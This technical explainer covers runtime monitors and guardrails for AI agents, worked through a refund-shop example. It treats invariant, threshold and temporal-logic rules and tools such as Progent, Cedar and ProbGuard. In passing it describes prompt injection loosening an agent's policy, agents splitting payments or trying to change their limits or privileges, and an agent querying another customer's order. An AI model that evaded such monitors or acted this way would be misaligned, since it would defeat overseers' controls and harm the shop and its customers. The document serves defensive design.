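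The conditions are ordinary functions, in Python for instance, so they can look up an order. A rule fires only if all its conditions are true, so enforcing rule I takes either two separate rules, one for the amount and one for the payment method, or a single function that checks for either fault. An action that triggers no rule goes ahead, so the language works like a forbidden list, although a condition can contain a permitted list.

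Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules in three domains:

- **Code.** An agent received 750 risky programming requests and tried to run code for 422 of them. The rules fired on 333 of these programs. That is 79%, or 91% without two categories in which the agent's code turned out not to have the fault in question. A human check then judged 58 of the 333 harmless.
- **Household robots.** In simulation, an agent completed up to 79% of the dangerous tasks in a category without rules, and none in any category with them. Its success on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%.
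- **Driving.** The rules prevented the violation in all eight scenarios in which a simulated car had broken a traffic law, had a collision or got stuck.

Checking the conditions took under three milliseconds on average for the code and robot agents, whose runs lasted 10 to 25 seconds. The code rules were written from the benchmark's descriptions of the risks, so the results are better evidence of what the language can express than of how well the rules would handle risks nobody had described.

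They also had OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model from 2024, write the rules. For code and robots, they gave o1 a tenth of the risky cases as examples, and its rules caught 87.26% of the risky code in the remaining cases. For driving, they gave it no such examples, and its rules prevented law-breaking in 5 of the 8 scenarios. For robots, the paper reports 95.56% precision and 70.96% recall. Precision normally means the share of blocked actions that were dangerous, and recall the share of dangerous actions that were blocked. But the paper also describes the 95.56% as the share of risky cases that the rules caught, which would make it the recall, so neither figure can be safely compared with those in other work.

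Current models would probably write better rules than o1 did, but people make the same kinds of mistakes. When the examples named certain sensitive files in a system folder, o1's rule protected those files but not similar ones nearby. Its rule about what may go on a hot stove did not flag a kettle full of wine as unsafe to heat, because it checked the object in the call but not the object's state. Its rule against speeding in fog or rain covered only the fast lane.

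### Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) starts from a list of permitted tool calls. Its policies consist of "allow" and "forbid" rules on tool names and arguments. The monitor checks the forbid rules first, then the allow rules, and blocks any call that matches neither.

A language model writes the policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. An email planted by an attacker might cause the model to loosen the policy, so Progent compares the old and new policies with an SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be satisfied. If *A* is the set of calls that the old policy allows and *A*′ the set that the new one allows, the change takes effect automatically only when *A*′ ⊆ *A*. Any other change needs approval. The proof is by induction, as described above. Each automatic change preserves the condition that the agent has no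 permission beyond the last approved set, so the condition holds until somebody approves a wider set.

In Shi and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo, 39.9% of planted attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, another benchmark of attacks on agents, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Progent caused little loss on legitimate tasks. Those figures come from a setting that approved every request for wider permissions. When a person reviewed the AgentDojo policies and requests, no attack succeeded, and only 6% of the changes needed approval.

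The guarantee is about permissions, so a policy that starts out too permissive can stay that way. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes the related criticism that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, which people find hard to write.

Progent's conditions compare arguments with fixed values and can't query the order database. The model could narrow the policy after the order lookup to allow refunds of at most $60 on this order to this card. But a second $60 refund would still pass unless the model narrowed the policy again after the first, so Rule I would need a separate check for repeat refunds.

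### Cedar

Cedar is an open-source language from AWS for deciding who may do what in an application. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, explain that a policy either permits or forbids an action, that the application supplies the data the policies need, and that Cedar denies any request that no policy permits. Rule I could look like this, with amounts in cents:

```
permit (
  principal,
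  action == Action::"Refund",
  resource is Order
)
when {
  context.amount > 0 &&
  context.amount <= resource.paid - resource.refunded &&
  context.method == resource.method
};
```

The choice of "permit" matters because Cedar skips any policy that can't read a value it needs, according to its documentation. If the order record has no price, Cedar skips the policy above and denies the refund because nothing else permits it. If the shop had instead written a broad permission to refund and a "forbid" policy for overpayments, Cedar would skip the "forbid" and allow the refund. One Cloud Please, a blog about cloud computing, gives an example of a policy that should have blocked connections from outside an administrators' network. The application left out a field for outside connections instead of setting it to "false", so Cedar skipped the policy and the connection went through.

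Cedar's designers chose this behavior so that one faulty policy out of a hundred couldn't block every request. Cedar returns a list of errors with each decision, so an application can still fail closed by having the monitor refuse any call for which the list isn't empty. Developers can also check policies in advance against a description of the data, which catches misspelled or missing fields. They also need to make sure no other policy permits refunds more broadly, since one matching "permit" is enough.

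The evidence for Cedar is about the language, not how agents behave. Cutler and colleagues used a proof assistant to prove properties of Cedar, including that it always denies an action that no policy permits. In their tests, Cedar reached decisions at least 28 times faster than OpenFGA and 42 times faster than Rego, two other policy languages. Cedar has no general loops, so a solver can compare two sets of policies and find a request that they treat differently.

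AWS has offered Cedar checks on agents' tool calls since March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). But according to AWS's *Schema constraints*, policies in that service can use the caller's identity and the call's arguments, not the application's own records. The policy above wouldn't work there because it needs the order's price. The shop could put the check inside the refund tool instead.

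### Blind spots and overly broad rules

Because a hard invariant checks one step against the current records, rule I misses the failures in traces B, C and E. It also can't detect a poor choice among permitted actions. Shi and colleagues give the example of an attacker who tricks a shopping agent into preferring the attacker's product over equally valid ones. And if the order record has the wrong price, the monitor will enforce the wrong price.

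A hard invariant has no override, so one that covers too much blocks useful work every time. When o1 was asked to write a rule to prevent harm from spilled liquids, it banned all pouring, so the robot couldn't water a houseplant. The hand-written rule blocked pouring only when the target wasn't on a list of things that may get wet, and that one rule prevented 96 of the dangerous tasks.

Overly broad rules can be hard to spot by reading. In an AWS example, one policy permits refunds under $100 for gold customers and another forbids refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers. Whoever wrote the second policy presumably meant to block large refunds and reversed the comparison. In Cedar, a "forbid" overrides a "permit", so gold customers get no refunds at all. Cedar's analysis tool finds this conflict before the policies go live.

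Rule I is too broad in one respect. It requires *m* = *M*, so a customer who has closed the card she paid with can't receive a refund. Dropping that condition would let her get one, but it would also remove the protection for everyone else. A narrower change is to let *m* also be a gift card that was already on her account when she placed the order, but only if the order record shows that the bank has rejected a refund to the original card. The monitor can read both facts from the shop's records, so the rule remains a hard invariant.

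## Setting threshold rules

Rule T limits refunds to $500 in any 24 hours. Whoever writes such a rule has to decide what to measure, whose actions to add together, what time window to use, what limit to set, and whether to check before or after the agent acts. The limit is the obvious decision, but a poor choice on any of the others can allow losses of twice the limit or more.

### What to measure

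A threshold can apply to a count, a sum, a rate, a number of distinct targets or a score. It is usually best to measure the harm itself, in its own units. The shop loses money, so T adds up dollars. A limit of six refunds a day would work about as well while every order costs about $80, but it would allow six $900 refunds once the shop started selling espresso machines.

In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) shows how large this gap can get for the fees developers pay to run language models. Many agent frameworks limit the number of steps or turns an agent may take, and some developers rely on that to control spending. Khan gave agents a task that made them retry repeatedly, with a budget of about half a cent. Under step limits, agents using the wordier models went far over the budget, by up to 1,395%.

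Counting distinct targets is useful when the harm depends on how many of them an agent reaches. An agent that looks up 300 different customers in an hour may be leaking addresses, even though no single lookup is wrong and no money has moved, whereas an agent that looks up one order 300 times is more likely to be stuck. A threshold rule can also use a score, which is a number that another program computes, such as an estimated probability of trouble.

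An agent can get around a limit on each payment by splitting a large payment into small ones, so the total needs its own limit. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that stores the cumulative outflow *o* and allows a transfer of *a* only if *o* + *a* ≤ 500. If the agent has already sent 350 and proposes another 300, the monitor blocks the transfer because the total would be 650. A second condition protects the limit, which may differ from 500 only if the agent's privilege level is at least 10. The agent starts at level 1 and has no permitted way to raise it. The threshold T needs the same protection, so the $500 should be kept in a setting that none of the agent's tools can change.

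Wu and colleagues wrote 90 test tasks: 30 with split payments, 30 with attempts to change the limit or the agent's privileges, and 30 harmless ones. Their monitor scored 100% with no false alarms for all five models that produced usable actions. Rules applied to each action separately scored 50% with four of the five, and a language model acting as judge scored from 43% to 100%. The monitor's perfect score was almost guaranteed because the tasks were built around the two conditions, and Wu and colleagues present the tests as illustrations of the mechanism rather than as statistics.

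Their formula also leaves out the time window that T needs. They call 500 a daily limit, but because *o* only grows, the formula makes it a lifetime limit. An agent using the formula without a window would permanently stop paying refunds after the first $500.

### Whose actions to add together

The same $500 means different things depending on whose refunds count towards it.

| Total kept for | What it catches | What it misses |
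|---|---|---|
| One session | A loop, or a customer who keeps asking | The same customer in a new session |
| One customer | Repeated claims from one account | Seven stolen accounts with one refund each |
| One agent | The seven refunds in trace B | Losses spread across several agents |
| The whole shop | Any combination of customers and agents | Small abuses that a busy shop's total hides |

If the shop runs ten copies of the agent and gives each its own $500 limit, the shop's real limit is $5,000. Dividing $500 into ten shares of $50 would restore the total, but then no agent could refund an $80 kettle. With two agents limited to $250 each, a busy agent has to stop after three $80 refunds, even if the other is idle and $260 of the shop's allowance is unused. A single shared total avoids these problems, but every agent's monitor then has to read and update the same record.

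A shop can set limits at several scopes and require each refund to pass all of them. For example, a limit of $160 per customer would stop one person with a stolen account long before T did, and T would still cap the damage from problems the shop hadn't anticipated.

### Which window

Many budgets reset at midnight because a calendar day is easy to program and explain. If T worked that way, the agent could refund $480 at 23:50 and another $480 at 00:10. Each day's total would be under $500, but the agent would have refunded $960 in twenty minutes. With any window that resets at a fixed time, an agent can spend almost twice the limit in a short period around the reset.

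A sliding window always covers the previous 24 hours. At 00:10 it still includes the $480 from 23:50, so the monitor refuses the next $80.

The list of recent refunds that T needs for this stays short in a kettle shop. A system with millions of events can instead store totals for the current hour and each of the previous 24, which takes 25 numbers however many events there are. Their sum covers slightly more than 24 hours, so the rule may refuse a payment a little early, but it never allows too much.

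A token bucket stores only the remaining allowance and the time it was last updated. The allowance refills at a steady rate up to a maximum, and each refund reduces it. If the maximum is *B* and the bucket refills by *R* a day, the agent can spend at most *B* + *R* in any 24 hours, because it can use up a full bucket and then spend the refill. Setting both to $500 would allow $1,000. To keep T's guarantee, the shop could set both to $250, but the agent could then make only three $80 refunds in quick succession.

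The problems a threshold rule can catch depend on the length of its window. An hourly limit catches a sudden burst of spending but misses a loss of $20 an hour that goes on all month, while a monthly limit may allow an agent to spend the whole month's budget in one morning. It often makes sense to use both a short window and a long one, each with its own limit.

### Choosing the limit

The shop can choose a limit by comparing how much it could afford to lose before somebody stepped in with how much it pays out in legitimate refunds on its busiest day. If the affordable loss is well above the legitimate total, any limit between the two will do. If it's below, no limit will work, and the shop has to measure something narrower, such as refunds per customer, or have someone available to approve refunds above the limit.

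For the honest side, a simple model gives a first estimate. If harmless calls arrive independently at a constant average rate, the number *N* in an hour follows a Poisson distribution. With an average of λ calls an hour, the probability of at least *n* is

P(*N* ≥ *n*) = 1 − Σ e^(−λ) λ^*j* / *j*!, summed over *j* from 0 to *n* − 1.

With λ = 2, a rule that fires at 6 calls in an hour raises a false alarm in about 1.7% of hours, or nearly three times a week. Raising the limit to 8 calls cuts false alarms by a factor of 15, to about 0.11% of hours, or roughly one every 38 days.

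Real activity is rarely this regular. A faulty batch of kettles produces a dozen complaints in one afternoon, a sale produces a wave of returns two weeks later, and hardly anyone asks for a refund at four in the morning. Suppose three hours in four are quiet, with a mean of 1 call, and the fourth is busy, with a mean of 5. The overall mean is still 2 calls an hour, but the firing rates change a lot.

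| Rule fires at | Steady mean of 2 | Quiet and busy hours, overall mean 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 calls | 1.7% of hours | 9.6% of hours |
| 8 calls | 0.11% of hours | 3.3% of hours |

The Poisson estimate is too low by a factor of about six at a limit of 6 calls, and by a factor of 30 at a limit of 8. It is therefore least reliable at high limits, which people choose when they want few false alarms. A quick check is to compare the variance of the hourly counts with their mean. The two are equal in a Poisson distribution, but in the bursty example the variance is 5 and the mean is 2.

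Rules with sliding windows also fire more often than these percentages suggest, because the percentages are for separate clock hours and a sliding window can catch a cluster that spans two of them. Suppose the shop makes $80 refunds as a Poisson process averaging two a day. The chance of seven or more in a given calendar day is 0.45%, or about one day in 220, but with its sliding window, T would refuse an honest refund about once every 41 days.

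If the shop has real records, it is better to set the limit from them. The developer computes the sliding 24-hour total at every refund in the past year, finds out what caused the highest values, and puts the limit above those that were legitimate. But three months of records cover only about 2,200 hours, so an event that happens in one hour in a thousand would appear only two or three times. Known bursts are easier to handle. Before a product recall, the manager can raise T for a week, with an expiry date so that nobody has to remember to lower it.

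None of this gives the share of alarms that are true, which also depends on how rare real harm is.

### Checking before or after the action

In trace B, the agent has made six refunds of $80 and proposes a seventh. If the monitor checks before the refund, it computes 480 + 80 = 560 and blocks it, so the total stays at $480. If it checks afterwards, the total reaches $560 and the monitor can stop only the eighth refund. The overshoot can be as large as the last action. It's $60 for the kettles, but if the seventh refund were for a $900 espresso machine, the total would reach $1,380 before the rule fired.

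Khan's catalogue of budget overruns suggests that many developers learned of overspending from their bills. Khan searched the public issue trackers of 21 agent projects for words such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop", and kept 110 reports from 2023 to 2026. Of these, 63 were confirmed overruns, and most of the rest were requests for budget features or admissions by maintainers that such features were missing. One user reported about $2,150 of unintended spending, and another spent $235 in four days on a coding agent.

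Sorted by cause, the 110 reports look like this:

| Cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 |
| Costs that users couldn't see properly | 22 |
| Inputs to the model that kept growing | 13 |
| Growth in stored data | 13 |
| No overall budget feature | 12 |
| Work spread across several sub-agents | 11 |
| Settings that the software silently ignored | 6 |
| Images and other media | 6 |

A second rater agreed only moderately with this sorting, so the exact counts aren't very reliable. The catalogue can't show how common overruns are either, because Khan looked for projects and reports that mentioned them.

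Khan found no case in which anything had stopped the overrun before a user paid, partly because the cases came from bug reports and few people report a limit that worked. But the budget tools that developers commonly add to stop an agent at a spending threshold often check after each call, so they let one call too many through. In a test with a two-cent budget, five common setups overshot in all 30 runs, some because they counted steps and others because they checked too late. Khan's own program, which set aside the estimated cost before each call, never overshot. The 30 runs were nearly identical, so they amount to little more than one observation per setup. A four-line counter that used the same estimate did equally well for a single agent.

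To check a threshold before an action runs, the monitor needs the action's size. A refund request includes its amount, but the cost of a model call depends on how much the model writes, so the monitor has to reserve an upper bound and return the difference later. Khan's default estimate reserved 6.2 times the true cost on average, with a median of 2.5 times. With a budget of five cents for 40 small tasks, the monitor allowed 22 and refused 18, and the final spend was just over four cents. A tighter estimate would have allowed more tasks but increased the risk of going over budget.

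#### Simultaneous updates

Checking beforehand isn't enough if two agents can check at the same time. Suppose the shop's total stands at $400 and two agents each propose an $80 refund. Both monitors read $400, compute a new total of $480, and allow the refund because $480 is within the limit. Together the refunds bring the total to $560, which is over the limit.

Khan reproduced this fault with three sub-agents that shared a budget of 60 units, each unit a thousandth of a cent. Every call cost 23 units. All three sub-agents checked the budget before any of them had recorded a cost, and together they spent 69. This happened in all 30 runs.

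As with rule I, the fix is for the monitor to lock the record and reserve the amount before the payment starts. Once the first agent has reserved its $80, the second agent reads a total of $480 and its monitor refuses the refund. If nobody knows whether a payment went through, the monitor keeps the reservation until somebody finds out. T needs its own lock because rule I locks only one order at a time, so two refunds on different orders would never wait for each other even though both change T's total.

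With a lock and reservations, Khan's sub-agents stayed within budget in every run, but only one of the three could make its call. Two calls would have used 46 of the 60 available, but the monitor reserved 31 for each, or 62 in total. Refunds don't have this problem, because the monitor reserves the exact amount.

Another repair in Khan's program is to divide the budget into separate parts before the sub-agents start. The program is written in Rust, a programming language whose compiler can reject code that uses the same value twice, so a developer who mistakenly gives one budget to two sub-agents gets an error message instead of an overspend. Each part has to be big enough for a sub-agent to act. When Khan split 60 units three ways, each sub-agent got 20 but needed to reserve 31, so none could act. With 100 units, all three could.

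### Knight Capital and limits on total exposure

On August 1, 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because a program kept sending orders. This account comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones for the exchanges. When Knight updated the router, a technician missed one of its eight servers, which still contained a function that Knight had stopped using years before. The new software reused an old setting that switched this function on. The function had once counted the shares bought or sold and stopped when an order was complete, but Knight had since moved the counter elsewhere in the program. So the server kept sending orders after the customers'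 orders were complete. For 212 customer orders, it made four million trades in 45 minutes. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning them.

One of Knight's limits capped the price of each order, but it didn't cover orders that arrived before the market opened, as these had, and it wouldn't have detected that there were far too many of them. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit. At the average rate they accumulated that morning, the account would have passed that limit in about a second.

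But the $2 million limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop an order. Knight's main monitoring tool showed positions after the trades had happened. It raised no alerts and didn't display the limits, so staff had to watch the screen and know the limits by heart. It also fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the position growing when the market opened, but couldn't tell where it came from.

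The market access rule, SEC Rule 15c3-5, already required more than this. The SEC says brokers must have controls reasonably designed to prevent orders that would exceed preset total credit or capital limits for each customer and for the broker itself. They must also have controls against duplicate orders and orders with the wrong price or size. The SEC found that Knight's tools couldn't prevent orders that broke a capital limit, and that its limits for some trading groups left out orders still waiting to be filled. This is the same mistake as leaving reservations out of a running total. Knight agreed to pay $12 million, and the SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the rule.

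A limit on total exposure can contain the loss from a failure like this one, even when nobody has predicted its cause. Nobody at Knight would have written a rule against an abandoned function running again on one server. A limit on the firm's whole position, checked before each order, wouldn't have prevented the fault, but it would have stopped the orders while the loss was still small. T does the same for the shop, so it is worth keeping even if I and S seem to cover every known way of losing money.

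### Detecting slow losses

T limits only the total refunded in 24 hours, so it can miss a theft spread over many days. Suppose honest refunds come to about $160 a day, and a thief using stolen accounts takes another $240. The daily total of $400 never reaches T, and after 30 days the thief has taken $7,200. Lowering T to $350 would catch this, but it would also block honest refunds on busy days.

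A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses over time. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for factory inspection. With *x* as the amount refunded on day *t*, the monitor updates a single number *S*:

*S*(*t*) = max(0, *S*(*t* − 1) + *x*(*t*) − *k*)

The rule fires when *S* reaches a limit *h*. The allowance *k* is about halfway between the normal level and the level the shop wants to detect. On a normal day, the daily amount *x* is below *k*, so *S* falls. *S* can't go below zero, so a quiet month doesn't offset a later theft. When *x* stays above *k*, the excess accumulates in *S*.

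For the thief, let *k* be $280 and *h* be $600. Each day adds $400 − $280 = $120 to *S*, so *S* reaches $600 on the fifth day and the rule fires. By then the thief has taken $1,200.

A CUSUM also detects an increase sooner when both rules have about the same rate of false alarms. With the same steady Poisson calls at 2 an hour, a fixed limit of 8 calls an hour gives a false alarm about every 910 hours, and a CUSUM with *k* = 3 and *h* = 7 gives one about every 890 hours. If the rate doubles to 4 an hour, the fixed limit takes about 20 hours on average to fire, and the CUSUM takes about 7.

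The fixed limit is better at catching sudden bursts. Eight calls in one hour trigger it immediately, but raise a CUSUM that starts at zero only to 5. A team that can spare the small extra effort should run both.

The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War, is the method behind this. After each observation, it adds the logarithm of how much likelier that observation is under harmful activity than under harmless activity. For Poisson counts with a harmless mean μ₀ and a harmful mean μ₁, an hour with *x* calls adds

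*x* ln(μ₁/μ₀) − (μ₁ − μ₀).

With means of 2 and 4 calls an hour, an hour with four calls adds 0.77 to the sum and an hour with two calls subtracts 0.61 from it. The test ends with an alarm if the sum reaches ln((1 − β)/α), and with an all-clear if it falls to ln(β/(1 − α)). Here α is the acceptable share of false alarms and β is the acceptable share of misses. For α = 1% and β = 10%, these limits are about 4.5 and −2.3.

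An all-clear makes sense for a single session, but an agent that runs for months can go wrong the day after it is cleared. CUSUM never gives a final all-clear, because it in effect restarts the test whenever the evidence drops to zero. Dividing the formula by ln 2 gives *x* − 2.89, so *k* is 2.89, which the example rounded to 3.

CUSUM may never detect a thief who takes less than $120 a day, because the total stays below *k*, and a run of busy honest days can set it off by mistake. The normal level also has to come from a period that someone has reviewed. If the monitor keeps re-estimating it from recent days, the theft gradually becomes part of the normal level. Because the rule fires on a pattern over several days, the refund that triggers it may be honest, so it's more sensible to send the alarm to a person or slow the agent down than to refuse that refund.

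### Limits on an estimated probability

The rules so far measure what has already happened and, at most, the pending action. A threshold can also apply to a prediction. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that estimates the probability that the agent will stay safe from now on, and fires when that probability drops below a limit θ.

Their example is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. An ordinary rule would fire when the ten minutes were up. ProbGuard works as follows:

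1. An expert picks yes-or-no facts that matter for safety, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state, and the expert marks some states as unsafe.
2. The developer records many runs and counts how often each state follows each other state. In the example, the stove went on in 31 of the 184 steps that started with the robot in the kitchen and the stove off, or 16.85%.
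3. These shares form a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of the next state depends only on the current one. To avoid treating every unseen change as impossible, the program can add one to the count of each change that the expert considers possible.
4. During a run, the monitor looks up the current state and computes the probability of never reaching an unsafe one.

Suppose a robot with the stove on stays in the kitchen and finishes safely 80% of the time. The other 20% of the time it leaves, and 30% of those departures end with the stove unattended for too long. The probability of staying safe is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.94 before the robot leaves and 0.7 after. If the rule fires when this probability falls below θ = 0.9, it fires as soon as the robot leaves the kitchen, while there is still time to turn back.

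Wang, Wei and colleagues tested this on simulated household tasks with an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Adding a warning to the agent's instructions whenever the rule fired cut unsafe behavior by 65.37%, and the agent completed 80.4% as many tasks as it did without a monitor. Halting the agent, the strictest setting, cut unsafe behavior by 93.60% but reduced task completion further.

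The monitor was also tested on a simulated self-driving car, which didn't use a language model, in seven scenarios that ended in a collision or a broken traffic law. It gave a warning before the violation in all seven, but how early depended heavily on the limit, θ. In one collision scenario, the warning came 0.34 seconds ahead with θ at 0.3, which is too short to be of much use, 1.76 seconds ahead at 0.5, and 23.87 seconds ahead at 0.7. The longest warning in any scenario was 15.84 seconds with a limit that raised no false alarms, and 38.66 seconds with stricter limits.

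Wang, Wei and colleagues give a formula for the number of recorded runs needed to guarantee that the estimated probability is close to the true one. Their driving tests used 30 runs per scenario, which they say is far fewer. So a θ of 0.9 doesn't mean that nine out of ten such runs end safely. It's safer to treat the estimate as a score and choose θ by trying it on recorded runs, as with any other limit.

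The list of states also limits how good the prediction can be. If the shop used this method for refunds and recorded only whether the customer had logged in, the estimate would be the same with $80 refunded today as with $480. The expert would have to add facts such as "more than $400 refunded in the last 24 hours", and the runs would have to include enough days like that to learn from. Using the method for T itself would be wasted effort, since the monitor can compute the next total exactly. Prediction is more useful where blocking the last step before the harm would be too late, as with a car that can no longer brake in time.

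## Writing sequence rules

Most sequence rules for agents follow one of four patterns:

- **A before B.** The agent must authenticate an order's owner before it refunds the order. This is rule S.
- **Never B after A.** Once a customer has disputed a payment with her bank, the agent must not refund that order, because the bank may return the money too.
- **A followed by B within a time limit.** The agent must send a confirmation within ten minutes of each refund.
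- **No B between A and C.** The agent must not change an order between the customer's approval of a refund and the refund itself. If it does, it needs a new approval.

Agents often get the order of steps wrong. *AgentLTL* tested how well seven open-weight models followed written procedures using simple arithmetic tools. Of the six types of check, every model did worst on the overall order of calls, with pass rates from 11% to 69%. Pass rates for arguments copied from the request were 74% to 100%. Many of the ordering errors seem to have been shortcuts, where a model skipped steps or ran them all at once.

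### Once, since, always and eventually

Temporal logic is a notation for statements about the order of events. Amir Pnueli proposed using it to check programs in 1977. Four of its operators cover the patterns above. A statement written with any of them is true or false at a given step of the trace.

- **Once *p*** (◆*p*) means that *p* is true now or was true at some earlier step.
- ***p* since *q*** (*p* 𝒮 *q*) means that *q* is true now or was true earlier, and *p* has been true at every step after that.
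- **Always *p*** (□*p*) means that *p* is true now and at every later step.
- **Eventually *p*** (◇*p*) means that *p* is true now or will be at some later step.

With → for "if … then", ¬ for "not" and a subscript for a time limit in minutes, the patterns look like this:

| Pattern | Formula |
|---|---|
| A before B | □(B → ◆A) |
| Never B after A | □(B → ¬◆A) |
| A followed by B within ten minutes | □(A → ◇≤10 B) |
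| No B between A and C | □(C → (¬B 𝒮 A)) |

The last formula also requires A to have happened, as the shop wants for approvals. A change blocks the refund only if it came after the latest approval, so a new approval makes the refund possible again.

The same sequence rule can often be written in terms of either future or past events. In *MENTOR*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) write "A before B" with the "weak until" operator, which forbids B until A happens, and forever if A never happens. Their formula accepts the same traces as the backward-looking formula □(B → ◆A). The backward-looking formula is easier to turn into a monitor by hand, because each check depends only on what has already happened.

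### Running rule S on traces C and D

For a single customer, rule S is □(refund → ◆login). Read literally, this would have the monitor search the whole trace for a login before every refund. Havelund and Roşu (2002), in *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties*, avoid the search by computing each value from the one before:

once *p* now = *p* now, or once *p* at the previous step

The monitor therefore needs a single stored bit, *m*, for "once login":

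1. At the start, *m* is false.
2. When the authentication tool reports a successful login, the monitor sets *m* to true.
3. When the agent proposes a refund, the monitor allows it only if *m* is true.

Trace C contains a refund and no login, and trace D a login followed by a refund.

| Trace | Event | *m* before | *m* after | Rule S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | Refund proposed | False | False | **Fires** |
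| D | Successful login | False | True | Quiet |
| D | Refund proposed | True | True | Quiet |

This is the two-state automaton for S again, with "unknown" as false and "authenticated" as true. The operator "since" has a similar update:

*p* since *q* now = *q* now, or both *p* now and *p* since *q* at the previous step

For the approval rule, the bit becomes true when the customer approves the refund and false when the agent changes the order. A longer formula needs one bit for each such operator, and the monitor updates the bits for the innermost operators first. The amount of computation at each step depends on the length of the formula, not on how long the agent has been running.

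The monitor must change the bit for S when the login succeeds, not when the agent proposes it. Some agents propose several calls at once. If a login and a refund arrive together, the monitor has to hold or refuse the refund until the login returns a result.

### Binding the login to the order's owner

If the rule kept only one bit for all customers, Alice's login would also permit a refund on Bob's order. An agent could realistically attempt this. In one of Kamath and colleagues' tests, an agent with AgentSpec rules authenticated one customer and then tried to look up somebody else's order.

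First-order temporal logic adds variables to the operators, along with "for all" (∀) and "there is" (∃). For an order *o* and a customer *c*, rule S becomes:

□ ∀*o* (refund(*o*) → ∃*c* (owner(*o*, *c*) ∧ ◆login(*c*)))

Whenever the agent refunds an order, a customer who owns that order must already have logged in. The variable *c* stands for the same customer in both conditions, so Alice's login can't satisfy the rule for Bob's order. As with rule I, the owner must come from the order record, not from anything the model writes.

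For ordinary orders, "every customer who owns the order has logged in" means the same thing as the version with "there is". But if the order number doesn't exist, the "there is" version refuses the refund, while the "every" version allows it because there is no owner who could fail the condition.

To run the formula, the monitor needs one bit per customer, as before. It can store these bits as the set of customers who have logged in, and check before each refund whether the order's owner is in the set.

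A missing link between events can also make a rule too strict. In an example from Anand and colleagues, a travel agent must check the distance before it books a trip and may not book flights under 500 km. If the rules ignored the route, checking the distance from Toronto to Chicago would allow a booking to Montreal, and a single short route would ban all later flights. Their monitor tracks each pair of cities separately.

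### Memory and time limits

The set of customers who have logged in never shrinks, so a login from last year would still permit a refund today, which the shop probably doesn't want. A modern computer could easily handle the set even if it grew to a million entries.

A time limit solves both problems. If the shop replaces ◆login(*c*) with ◆≤30 login(*c*), a login counts for only 30 minutes. The monitor stores only the time of each customer's latest login, because if any earlier login is recent enough, the latest one is too. It deletes entries older than 30 minutes. With 200 customers logging in each hour, the monitor stores about 100 entries at a time.

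The shop could also tie the login to the conversation by requiring that the session has not ended since the customer logged in. This handles long conversations better, but it relies on something reliably marking the end of the session.

Metric first-order temporal logic combines variables with time limits. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) states four rules for agents in this logic, in a form that MonPoly, an existing monitoring program, can check. The policy is also written as a Python program that enforces it while the agent runs, and as a file in the policy language Rego that an auditor can run on stored traces. The Python and Rego versions gave the same verdicts on all 720 test traces. Writing a rule twice is a good way to catch translation errors, but a misunderstanding of the policy would probably appear in both versions.

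### Verdicts on an unfinished trace

A monitor usually has to judge a trace before it is complete. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2011) defines three possible verdicts for an incomplete trace. A rule is permanently violated if every continuation of the trace would break it, and permanently satisfied if every continuation would satisfy it. Otherwise the rule is still open.

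Suppose the agent authenticates a customer, refunds her order and sends a confirmation.

| Rule | After the login | After the refund | After the confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refund before this customer's login | Permanently satisfied | Permanently satisfied | Permanently satisfied |
| A confirmation is eventually sent | Open | Open | Permanently satisfied |
| Every refund is eventually confirmed | Open | Open | Open |

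In trace C, the refund permanently violates the rule in the first row. The rule in the last row never gets a verdict while the agent is running, because an unconfirmed refund might still be confirmed at the next step, and after a confirmation the agent might make another refund. The full version of S, which covers all customers, also stays open as long as the agent follows it, because the next refund could be for an order whose customer hasn't logged in. A monitor that blocks violations has to allow actions that leave a rule open, or the agent couldn't do anything.

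When the session ends, every open rule gets a final verdict. A missing confirmation then counts as a violation, but the agent can no longer send it. *AgentLTL* leaves such rules to a check of the completed trace.

The shop can do better by making the end of the session an action that the monitor can block. Anand and colleagues' agents finish by calling a "done" tool. Their monitor keeps a list of open duties, such as a booking that the user asked for, and blocks "done" until the agent has fulfilled them or reached a preset number of calls. This works only if the agent decides when to stop. If the customer closes the chat window, the monitor can only report the missing confirmation to the staff.

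### Adding a deadline

"The agent confirms every refund within ten minutes" can fail at a definite moment. If the agent pays a refund at 10:00 and sends no confirmation, the violation is certain just after 10:10. The monitor can detect it like this:

1. After each refund, it stores the order number and the time.
2. When the agent sends a confirmation for that order, it compares the two times, fires if more than ten minutes have passed, and deletes the entry.
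3. Once a minute, it checks the oldest entry and fires if that entry is more than ten minutes old.

The monitor needs step 3 because a stalled agent makes no calls. If the monitor ran only when the agent made a call, a refund could go unconfirmed all weekend without the rule firing. The monitor uses little memory because it stores only refunds that still await confirmation.

Deadlines can also be set in steps. *SoK* gives the example of an alarm that must go off within *k* steps, which basic past-time logic can express without a clock. After *k* steps, the monitor checks whether the alarm went off. But a stalled agent takes no steps, so it would never miss such a deadline.

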